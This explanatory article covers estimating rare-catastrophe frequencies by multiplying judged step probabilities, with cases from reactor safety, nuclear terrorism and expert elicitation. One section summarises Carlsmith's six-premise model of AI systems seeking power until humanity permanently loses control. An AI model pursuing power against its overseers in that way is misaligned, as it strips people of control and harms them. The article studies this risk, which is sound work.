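# Estimating the frequency of unprecedented catastrophes by multiplying judged step probabilities

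## How a chain of judgements becomes a frequency

Some catastrophes, such as a pandemic started by a terrorist, have happened too rarely, if ever, for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting past cases. Analysts who need a number usually split the event into steps and ask specialists how likely each step is. They then multiply how often the sequence starts by the chance of each step and, often, by the size of the damage. The result, called a chained estimate, is a frequency or an expected amount of harm. Nuclear engineers developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Analysts have since applied it to laboratory accidents, terrorism and, in the last few years, biological and cyber attacks by people who use AI systems.

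### Why counting fails

Counting works well for common events. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first large chained estimate for nuclear reactors. It reports that about 15 million car accidents happened in the United States in 1971 and that roughly one in 300 caused a death, which makes 50,000 deaths a year. The rate changes little from year to year, so it also serves as a forecast. A rate like this, measured per year or per attempt, is called a base rate.

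Reactor accidents had no usable base rate because commercial reactors of the type in question had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. The NRC said the risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

Taken literally, a count of zero meltdowns gives a frequency of zero, which hardly anyone would accept for a reactor. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a frequentist may assign probability 0 to an event absent from the data, while a Bayesian starts from a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) and ends up with a probability above zero. It is hard to determine how far above zero the estimate should be. If meltdowns came at a rate of one per 67 reactor-years, 200 reactor-years would still pass without one about 5% of the time. A clean record of that length is therefore evidence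 against much higher rates, but it is nearly useless for distinguishing one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years from one per million. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those two rates mean a meltdown every ten years or every ten thousand.

An analyst estimating the frequency of an event that has never happened can borrow a base rate from a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to stand in for it. The analyst can also extrapolate from smaller events. If a river has never risen more than 35 feet above its normal level, a curve fitted to its smaller floods may still support an estimate of how often it will rise 40 feet, though the NRC doubted that the same curve would hold for 50.

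Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded by splitting it into likelier parts. The NRC gives the example of a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row. Nobody has seen this happen, but its probability is 0.5<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Coin flips suit this method very well because they are all alike, long experience has settled their probability, and no flip affects the next, whereas the steps in a plot to release a pathogen have none of these properties.

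### The chain rule

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI give a general formula that multiplies three terms: how often something starts the sequence, the probability that the sequence is then completed, and the harm if it is. For cyberattacks, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. As an invented example, if ten groups each make two attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $3 million of damage per success, the product is $3 million a year.

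The middle term, the probability of the whole sequence, is itself a product. For three steps A, B and C the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A example with counts shows why the multiplication rule holds. Imagine 1,000 attempts to make and release a toxin. In 100 of them the group gets the ingredients, in 20 of those 100 it makes the toxin, and in 5 of those 20 it releases it. The three fractions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. Their product is 0.005, or 5 in 1,000, because the intermediate counts cancel. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) give the two-event version in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a training text for NRC staff, and note that it is true for any events. The rule is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent.

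Each step probability must be the judged chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that only 30 of all 1,000 groups could make the toxin if given the ingredients, and that 20 of these 30 are among the 100 that obtained the ingredients. This is plausible, since groups that are good at one task tend to be good at the other. A specialist who thinks of groups in general will answer 0.03 for the second step, but the correct input is 0.2, the share of groups with the ingredients that could make the toxin. Using 0.03 makes the product 0.00075, which is nearly seven times too low even though the multiplication is correct.

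Since the arithmetic is exact, errors come from the judged probabilities or the choice of steps. If an analyst leaves out an easier route to the same disaster, the product may be correct for the modelled route but far too low for the disaster as a whole. Vesely and colleagues treat any such model as a perception of reality that the decision then depends on, and they want most of the effort to go into making that perception accurate.

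### Frequency, probability and expected harm

A number such as "one in 10,000" means little unless the reader knows what it refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* distinguishes the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year. The yearly chance can be large even when the chance per interaction is tiny.

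An annual frequency is the average number of events per year. It can be greater than one, as with three burglaries a year, and so it is not a probability. If events strike at random moments and at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in a given period is

1 − exp(−rate × years)

For small values this is almost the same as rate × years. The NRC estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 200 years for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. Over 30 years, such a fleet would average 0.15 melts and have a 14% chance of at least one. Over 200 years it would average one melt, but the chance of at least one would be 63%, because some 200-year periods would have more than one and others none.

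An event expected "once in 10,000 years" could happen in any year, and the chance of it happening within a century is about 1%. The constant rate is also an assumption, and the NRC warned readers not to multiply its per-reactor figure by the 1,000 reactors then expected for the year 2000, because later plants would differ from the two it had studied.

Expected harm also accounts for damage. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives the common engineering definition of risk as probability per year times consequences, in units such as euros per year. By this measure, an accident that kills one person every year equals one that kills 10,000 people once every 10,000 years, because both cause one expected death a year. The NRC used the same pair of accidents and observed that society generally takes the single large disaster much harder.

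Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, also thought the product misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk by three questions (what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences) and wanted the answer as a curve showing the chance of at least each level of damage. The reactor results show what a single number leaves out. The NRC expected the typical core melt to kill fewer than one person. The chance per reactor per year was one in 20,000 for any core melt, one in 3 million for a melt that killed ten or more people, and one in 100 million for a melt that killed a thousand or more. A melt that deadly was therefore 5,000 times less likely than a core melt of any kind.

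### Chance and ignorance

Two analysts can both estimate that an event has a frequency of one in 100 a year and mean different things. One studies a type of accident with a long record and knows that it happens once a century on average. The other studies an attack that may not be feasible. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is impossible and a 10% chance that it happens once a decade on average. The expected frequency is the average number of events per year across these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.01 in both cases, and the two analysts would give nearly the same probability of an event next year.

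Over a century, the accident has a 63% chance of happening at least once, but the attack has a chance of only about 10%. If the attack is possible, it will almost certainly happen within the century, and if it is impossible, it never will. Putting the average rate of 0.01 into the formula would wrongly give 63% for the attack as well. The analyst has to apply the formula to each candidate rate separately and then average the results. After thirty years without either event, the first analyst has no reason to change the estimate, but the second should lower the expected frequency from one in 100 a year to about one in 1,800, since an attack that happens once a decade would probably have happened by then.

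The accident's timing varies by chance, and would do so even if the analyst knew the rate perfectly. The second analyst is uncertain about the rate itself, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick used a separate word for each. They defined frequency as what one would measure by running the same situation a great many times, if only in a thought experiment, and probability as a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know a frequency can therefore spread probability over its possible values, which they called "probability of frequency".

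A judge can summarise uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a 90% range, the interval in which the judge puts 90% of the probability. When a specialist gives a range for a step probability, a wider range means the specialist knows less about that probability.

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers draw the steps in one of two ways. One is an event tree, which runs forward from a trigger. In the NRC's simplified example, the trigger is a large pipe break in the reactor's cooling system. The tree then forks at each of four safeguards: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity, and containment. Each safeguard works or fails, which gives sixteen paths. But a power failure disables the other safeguards, so the forks after it are unnecessary, and deleting them removes about half the paths. A path's frequency is the frequency of the pipe break times the probabilities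 along its branches. Each of these probabilities is conditional on what happened earlier on the path, as the chain rule requires, so the same safeguard can have a different failure probability on different paths.

A fault tree runs backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the safety systems need both alternating and direct current. Losing either stops them, so the tree joins the two causes with an OR gate. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the two add up to about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the station's diesel generators both fail, so the tree joins those causes with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities using the chain rule. The analyst continues down the tree to components with failure records, such as pumps and valves. Fault trees can thus supply the probabilities for the forks of an event tree.

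The combination of event trees and fault trees came out of a long search for a believable accident probability, which the NRC's historian recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had widely differing estimates for a major reactor accident. A 1957 poll of experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, a contractor in the 1960s could say only that it was no likelier than one in 500, and another exercise produced figures between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−16</sup>. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate. Some 60 people spent three years and about four million dollars on the study, WASH-1400, and founded the discipline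 now known as probabilistic risk assessment. They estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000, fifty times the one in a million that officials had assumed. The study was poorly received, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 restored its standing.

Rasmussen's team could base the bottom of each fault tree largely on counts, because pumps and valves had been failing in power stations and chemical plants for decades. Most later users of the method lack such data. Where it had no counts, the team sometimes made no estimate. For example, it left sabotage out of the totals because it could find no convincing way to estimate the probability that someone would attempt it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system fails, which suits engineered plant much better than AI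 systems in open-ended use.

Estimates of deliberate misuse rely on the same trees and multiplication as the reactor study, but their inputs are mostly expert judgements. Murray and colleagues have little historical data on AI-enabled attacks, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists.

### Four steps at one in ten

An imaginary attack will serve as a test case. Someone attempts it once a year, and success takes four steps in a row. Specialists judge each step probability to be 0.1, with a 90% range from 0.033 to 0.3, so they would not be surprised to be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Multiplying the best guesses gives

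1 attempt a year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 successes a year

or one in 10,000 a year. Put as a count, of 10,000 attempts about 1,000 would get past the first step, 100 past the second, 10 past the third and one past the last. The chance of at least one success is about 0.1% over a decade and 1% over a century. If a success would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is one death a year.

None of the four judgements looks outlandish. Much of the method's appeal is that specialists can judge probabilities like one in ten, which they have often seen in practice, instead of one in 10,000, which hardly anyone has a feel for. But the calculation so far uses only the best guesses, and including the ranges can change the answer considerably.

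## Choosing the steps, and the routes left out

An analyst has to choose the steps before any specialist can judge them, and this choice alone can change the answer greatly. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten steps and 0.12 for twenty. If each has a probability of 0.8, the products are 0.11 and 0.012. With twenty steps, the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, which few specialists could defend at any single step, changes the result by a factor of ten.

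In principle, the number of steps should not affect the estimate. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of building a working device, and the analyst divides the work into five parts. The five conditional probabilities must multiply to 0.5, so they must average about 0.87. A specialist who gives 0.7 for each part has cut the estimate from 0.5 to 0.17 without learning anything new about the group. But 0.7 sounds sensible for one part of a difficult job, and the arithmetic does not reveal the error.

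### Two models of nuclear terrorism

Two estimates of nuclear terrorism show how large the effect can be. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2006) worked through an example in which terrorists have a 29% chance of detonating a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) gave a single attempt less than one chance in a million of succeeding, even on assumptions he considered absurdly generous to the terrorists.

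Bunn assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

| Route | Chance that an attempt uses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
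| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes together | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

The group must then turn what it has acquired into a working bomb (probability 0.4) and deliver and detonate it (0.7). An attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a successful attempt is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible set. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of building the bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8%.

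Mueller divides the nuclear terrorism scenario he considers most likely into twenty hurdles. The terrorists must find poorly guarded highly enriched uranium, corrupt insiders who then stay loyal, smuggle the uranium across borders during a manhunt, equip a machine shop without arousing suspicion, and so on until a team sets off an untested bomb at the target. If they have a 50% chance at each hurdle, they succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. Mueller considers one chance in three more realistic, which lowers the odds to one in 3,486,784,401.

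Since these figures are for one attempt, they should be compared with Bunn's 0.056, or about one in 18. Even Mueller's higher figure is about 59,000 times lower. The gap comes from the number of steps, because Mueller gives the terrorists a slightly better chance at each one. He puts it at 0.5 per hurdle, while Bunn's probabilities for three steps in a row (acquire, build, deliver) are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, with a geometric mean of 0.38. Three hurdles at 0.5 would give 0.125, more than double Bunn's result. For twenty hurdles to match Bunn's result, the terrorists would need a chance of 0.87 at each.

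The routes Mueller left out explain little of the gap between his estimate and Bunn's. Mueller excludes the theft of a finished bomb and the gift of one by a state, because even most alarmed analysts consider these routes less likely. If Bunn had counted only theft by insiders, the route closest to Mueller's scenario, his ten-year figure would have fallen from 29% to 14%. That would narrow the gap by a factor of about two, but the two estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

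The estimate depends heavily on how likely a group is to clear the later hurdles once it has cleared the earlier ones. Several of Mueller's hurdles concern loyalty, leaks and detection. A gang that has bribed insiders, stolen uranium and carried it across a border with the police in pursuit has shown that it can keep a secret, so one chance in three looks low for the next hurdle that requires secrecy. Mueller tried to make the hurdles effectively independent but concedes that some are linked. He argues that this hardly matters, because raising his estimate of one in 3.5 billion a thousandfold would still give only one in 3.5 million.

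The correction could be far larger than that. If a group had one chance in three at each of the first five hurdles and then, because it had proved itself, a 0.9 chance at each of the other fifteen, it would succeed about once in 1,200 attempts. That is three million times as often as Mueller's lower figure implies. These numbers are invented, but they are no more arbitrary than a one-in-three chance at every hurdle.

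Mueller's list could also have been longer. He notes that some hurdles combine several tasks, and that he could have split the fifth, which covers scams, police stings and poor-quality uranium, into three. That would have divided the final probability by four if the chance of clearing each hurdle were one half, or by nine if it were one third, even though the terrorists' task would have been the same.

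Bunn's short chain makes it easy to overlook something, because whoever supplies the 0.4 for building a bomb has to weigh blueprints, machine tools, recruitment and months of secrecy in a single judgement. Mueller's list is a good inventory of what that number has to cover, though multiplying twenty flat guesses is a poor way to estimate it. Neither author claims much precision. Mueller calls his calculation tentative and perhaps simply illustrative, and Bunn warns that the choice of model structure typically adds far more uncertainty than the input values.

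### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful account, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

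Trump won the nomination, but this proves little by itself, since an event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky has better evidence from partway through the race. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Part of this gap may not be due to error, because traders in March knew how comfortably Trump had passed the first four stages, while Silver, writing the previous August, had to average over all the ways he might pass them, including narrowly. Even so, a threefold gap suggests that Silver had not fully imagined how strong a candidate who survived four stages would probably be.

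Yudkowsky blames three errors. First, analysts don't judge the later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, or they try to but adjust their estimates too little, because an imagined success surprises them less than a real one. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. In Arbital's example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. Third, people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way.

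That advice goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, and all three errors are mistakes in applying it. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely, and that he would like to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that the top forecasters used such breakdowns "all the time".

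This recollection and the case against the method are both only anecdotal. A fair test would compare many multi-stage forecasts with what happened, and neither side made that comparison. Yudkowsky's evidence for a systematic bias towards low answers is thin, since he offered one nomination and one forecast about reviving the dead, which nobody can check yet.

### Telling the errors apart

The errors need separate remedies. An analyst who knows that step probabilities must be conditional can still make the first error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make most of the later failures less likely (nine of ten, by the commenter's count), including the failure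 to ever develop the technology for revival. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking the specialist to explain how the earlier steps might have succeeded before asking about the next one.

A specialist who gets the conditions right may still be reluctant to give high probabilities. If the true chance is 0.99 at each of twenty steps, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.82. A cautious specialist who never goes above 0.9 will put it at 0.12 at most. Yudkowsky observes that the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages required about 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, and that these numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read the research on overconfidence.

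*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. More than half of the stated odds were above 50 to 1. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, which should mean being right 99% of the time, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. So people do not always give probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, which is a reason not to raise every step probability by default. However, choosing between two causes of death is a different task from judging a step in a plot.

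A safer remedy is to ask for the probability of a whole block of steps as well as of each step. If a specialist gives five steps 0.7 each but says that a group would get through all five about half the time, the product of the step probabilities (0.17) conflicts with the block estimate (0.5), and the specialist has to reconsider one of them. This check shows when the result depends heavily on the number of steps, though it does not show which answer is right.

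### Routes that nobody listed

Better step probabilities cannot make up for a missing route, and even engineers of physical systems miss some routes. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

An obvious safeguard is to add a line for "all other routes" and ask specialists to fill it in. In an experiment first published in 1978, the same three psychologists tested how well people do this. Some students saw a full fault tree for a car that fails to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown.

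If people noticed what was missing, the "all other problems" branch of a pruned tree should have absorbed the share that the full-tree group gave to the missing branches. It absorbed only a fraction of it:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" needed on the pruned tree | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
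| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than that description suggests. On the same pruned tree, they moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people with more knowledge of a subject were less biased by pruned trees but still did not adjust completely. The "needed" column measures consistency between groups, because the experiment did not compare the answers with repair records.

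In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. This is more worrying for chained estimates, because leaving out branches lowered the overall estimate as well as distorting the shares.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people fail to make up for missing branches and found that the main one was availability. People judge a cause to be likely if examples of it come to mind easily, and the branches on the page bring their own examples to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to also contributed. If availability is the main reason, specialists should write down their own routes before they see the analyst's tree. Asking them afterwards whether anything is missing will probably recover less than half of the missing routes.

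### Too many routes

Analysts can just as easily overestimate the risk. Suppose an analyst lists 100 independent routes to a disaster, and a specialist who dislikes very small numbers gives each a 1% chance. The probability that at least one route leads to disaster is then 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the true chance per route is 0.1%, the probability should be about 10%. The same preference for moderate numbers produces an underestimate when a disaster requires a long chain of steps.

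Routes can also overlap, or the same attackers may have to choose between them. Bunn avoids double counting by making the probabilities of choosing each route add up to one, so adding a fifth route would reduce the combined share of the other four. If he had instead assumed that every attempt included all four routes, each with an independent chance of success, the chance of acquiring a bomb or its material would have risen from 0.20 to 0.57, and the ten-year risk from 29% to about 65%. The higher figure is not absurd, because a determined group may well try a second route after the first fails. But an analyst should use it only after judging that groups behave this way, given their limited time and money.

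Experiments suggest that describing an event in more detail makes it seem more likely. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of the 1978 article on the car experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two. Extra detail within the existing branches had only small effects. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar pattern in judgements about causes of death. One group put the chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. People who judged the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

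An analyst can raise or lower an estimate without changing any facts. Dividing a route into more steps tends to lower the product, and dividing a disaster into more routes tends to raise the sum. Mueller divides a single route into twenty hurdles, and this combination of many steps and few routes is the most likely to produce a low estimate.

### Does breaking a problem down help?

People are bad at combining steps in their heads, which specialists would have to do if asked for the final probability directly. This is a reason to write out the steps, even though that can go wrong in many ways.

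Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, described to participants a production line with four independent steps. Some saw the chance of error at each step and estimated the chance of at least one error in the finished product. Others saw the chance of error-free work at each step and estimated the chance of a product with no errors. Calculating either answer correctly involves multiplication. Over three experiments, people showed some grasp of how the chances should behave, but they used shortcuts based on addition in all except the simplest cases.

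These shortcuts can work surprisingly well. If the four error chances are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, adding them gives 8%, and the exact answer is 7.8%. Adding works because the chances are small and one error is enough. It doesn't work when several unlikely things must all happen. Juslin and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people overestimated the probability of such combinations, as they would if they averaged the separate probabilities. In the imaginary attack, where each of the four steps has a one in ten chance, averaging gives one in ten, which is a thousand times the correct answer.

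People have similar trouble with risks that repeat. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2008) reviews experiments from 1997 in which James Doyle told participants that a house had, for example, a 0.005 chance per year of being hit by a natural hazard. He then asked for the chance of at least one hit over periods of up to 50 years. The most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, and nobody used the correct formula. Over 50 years this shortcut gives 25% instead of the correct 22%, so the error is small when the yearly risk is small. With larger risks, the shortcut led some participants to give probabilities above one.

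These studies support leaving the multiplication to a calculator, but they don't show that people judge the parts better than the whole. The closest evidence comes from quantities that researchers can check. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) found that breaking an estimate into factors improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, and often reduced accuracy otherwise. The frequency of a catastrophe is both extreme and uncertain, which is encouraging. But their participants knew something about each factor, whereas a specialist judging a step that no terrorist has attempted may know as little about that step as about the whole.

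### Six premises about AI takeover

All of these problems came up in an early estimate of the risk from AI. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced abilities | 65% |
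| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

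The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, which takes only modest changes to the inputs. For instance, adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises brings the product to 12%. His chain is short and explicitly conditional, so it avoids the most obvious errors. However, a specialist who doubts the third premise may still find it hard to imagine a world in which it is true and to judge the fourth and fifth premises on that assumption.

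Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers AI takeover very likely, objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. He thinks there are many routes to ruin, and that a good outcome requires several things to go right. To illustrate, suppose that survival needs five successes in a row and that a cautious specialist gives each an 80% chance. Survival then has a 33% chance and ruin 67%. Reluctance to go above 80% would lower an estimate of ruin in Carlsmith's format, but it raises the estimate in Soares's.

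An analyst can use this reversal as a test by asking the same specialist for both chains. If each chain covers every way its outcome can happen, the two products should add up to 100%. If the specialist arrives at 5% for ruin and 33% for survival, 62% is missing, and the specialist has to find out whether the probabilities given to some steps are too low or whether there are routes that neither chain contains.

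## Getting a probability for each step from experts

After choosing the steps, the analyst usually has to ask experts for the probability of each one. Wording matters more than in an ordinary survey because the analyst multiplies the answers. If awkward wording leads experts to triple each of four step probabilities, the final estimate rises 81-fold. In a structured elicitation, experts therefore answer the same carefully worded questions in private, give their reasons, and know in advance how the analyst will combine their answers.

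### Writing the question

A good question for experts specifies the attackers, the steps they have already completed, what counts as success and how long they have. An example is "Of 1,000 groups of about ten people without state support, all of which have obtained the ingredients undetected, how many would make a usable batch within a year?" If the question is only "Could a terrorist group make the toxin?", one expert will picture a lone amateur and another a well-funded organisation, and they will disagree without knowing why.

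Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking experts for counts wherever possible, because questions about counts are less ambiguous than direct questions about probabilities. They also want at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to check the questions.

Questions about narrow steps are harder to word. Murray and colleagues warn that experts judging a narrow step may each imagine a different way of doing it, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack. Murray and colleagues usually don't split a step if they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

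### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the panel's answers between rounds.

Hemming and colleagues aim for ten to twenty experts, although studies find little improvement beyond six to twelve. Age, experience and publications are poor predictors of who will judge well. Past performance on very similar questions is the best predictor, but analysts rarely have a record of it for the experts they are considering. Hemming and colleagues therefore mainly require that experts understand the questions, and they try hard to make the panel diverse.

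Each expert studies the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. In earlier tests, experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence level.

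The analyst then rescales all the ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new limits are:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert thinks that 50 to 200 of the 1,000 groups would succeed, with a best guess of 100, and is 60% sure of the range. The 90% range is then 25 to 250. A colleague with the same best guess gives a lowest value of 20 and is only 50% sure. The formula puts her lower limit at −44. The analyst has to raise this to zero, which implies that the step might be impossible, although the colleague never suggested that. Experts therefore need to correct the rescaled ranges for small step probabilities. Hemming and colleagues use the formula mainly so that the panel can compare answers, and they encourage experts to make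 corrections in the second round.

Hemming and colleagues don't ask for a confidence level when the question is about a single event, such as whether one particular group will succeed, because experts find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. Murray and colleagues ask for one even when the answer is a step probability. This is reasonable if the question is about a count out of 1,000 groups, since an expert can be more or less sure of a count.

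The experts then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts do not have to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analyst combines these final answers, usually with equal weights.

In one exercise, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a section of the Great Barrier Reef. The average estimate was 10.16 before discussion and 0.32 after it, and the true value was 0.14. The discussion mainly corrected one outlier. The other experts had all started at 0.5 or below, so the median would have been fairly close from the beginning, and only three people changed their answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found more generally that pooled answers were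 almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that discussion improved accuracy further.

This procedure can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. A model of one type of cyberattack can have tens of parameters, and Murray and colleagues want most of them estimated at about five levels of AI capability. Partly because of the time required, they have also tried using language models as simulated experts. To test their review process, they sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. He was clearly not approving whatever he saw, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has many past attacks to compare against.

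### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a different approach in the 1980s, called the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, experts in a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts, who aren't expected to know such a figure, give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The outer two values form a 90% range.

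Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how these answers become weights. The three values divide the scale into four intervals. For an expert who judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall into these intervals on about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the questions. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the shares observed on M questions, the analyst calculates:

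2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a very good match, and a score below 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

Since experts could do fairly well on this test by giving enormous ranges, the analyst also calculates an informativeness score for each question:

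Σ f ln(f/r)

Here f is the probability the expert gives each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and r is the share of the scale the interval covers. The score is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the scale, and it generally rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times average informativeness, and experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight.

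As an invented example, three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0% to 100%. All of them give a median of 50% every time, so they differ only in the width of their ranges. Five of the true values are below 50% and five above. With a cutoff of 0.05, the weights are:

| Expert | 90% range | Truths outside it | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
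| Ana | 30–70% | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Ben | 40–60% | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Carla | 45–55% | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

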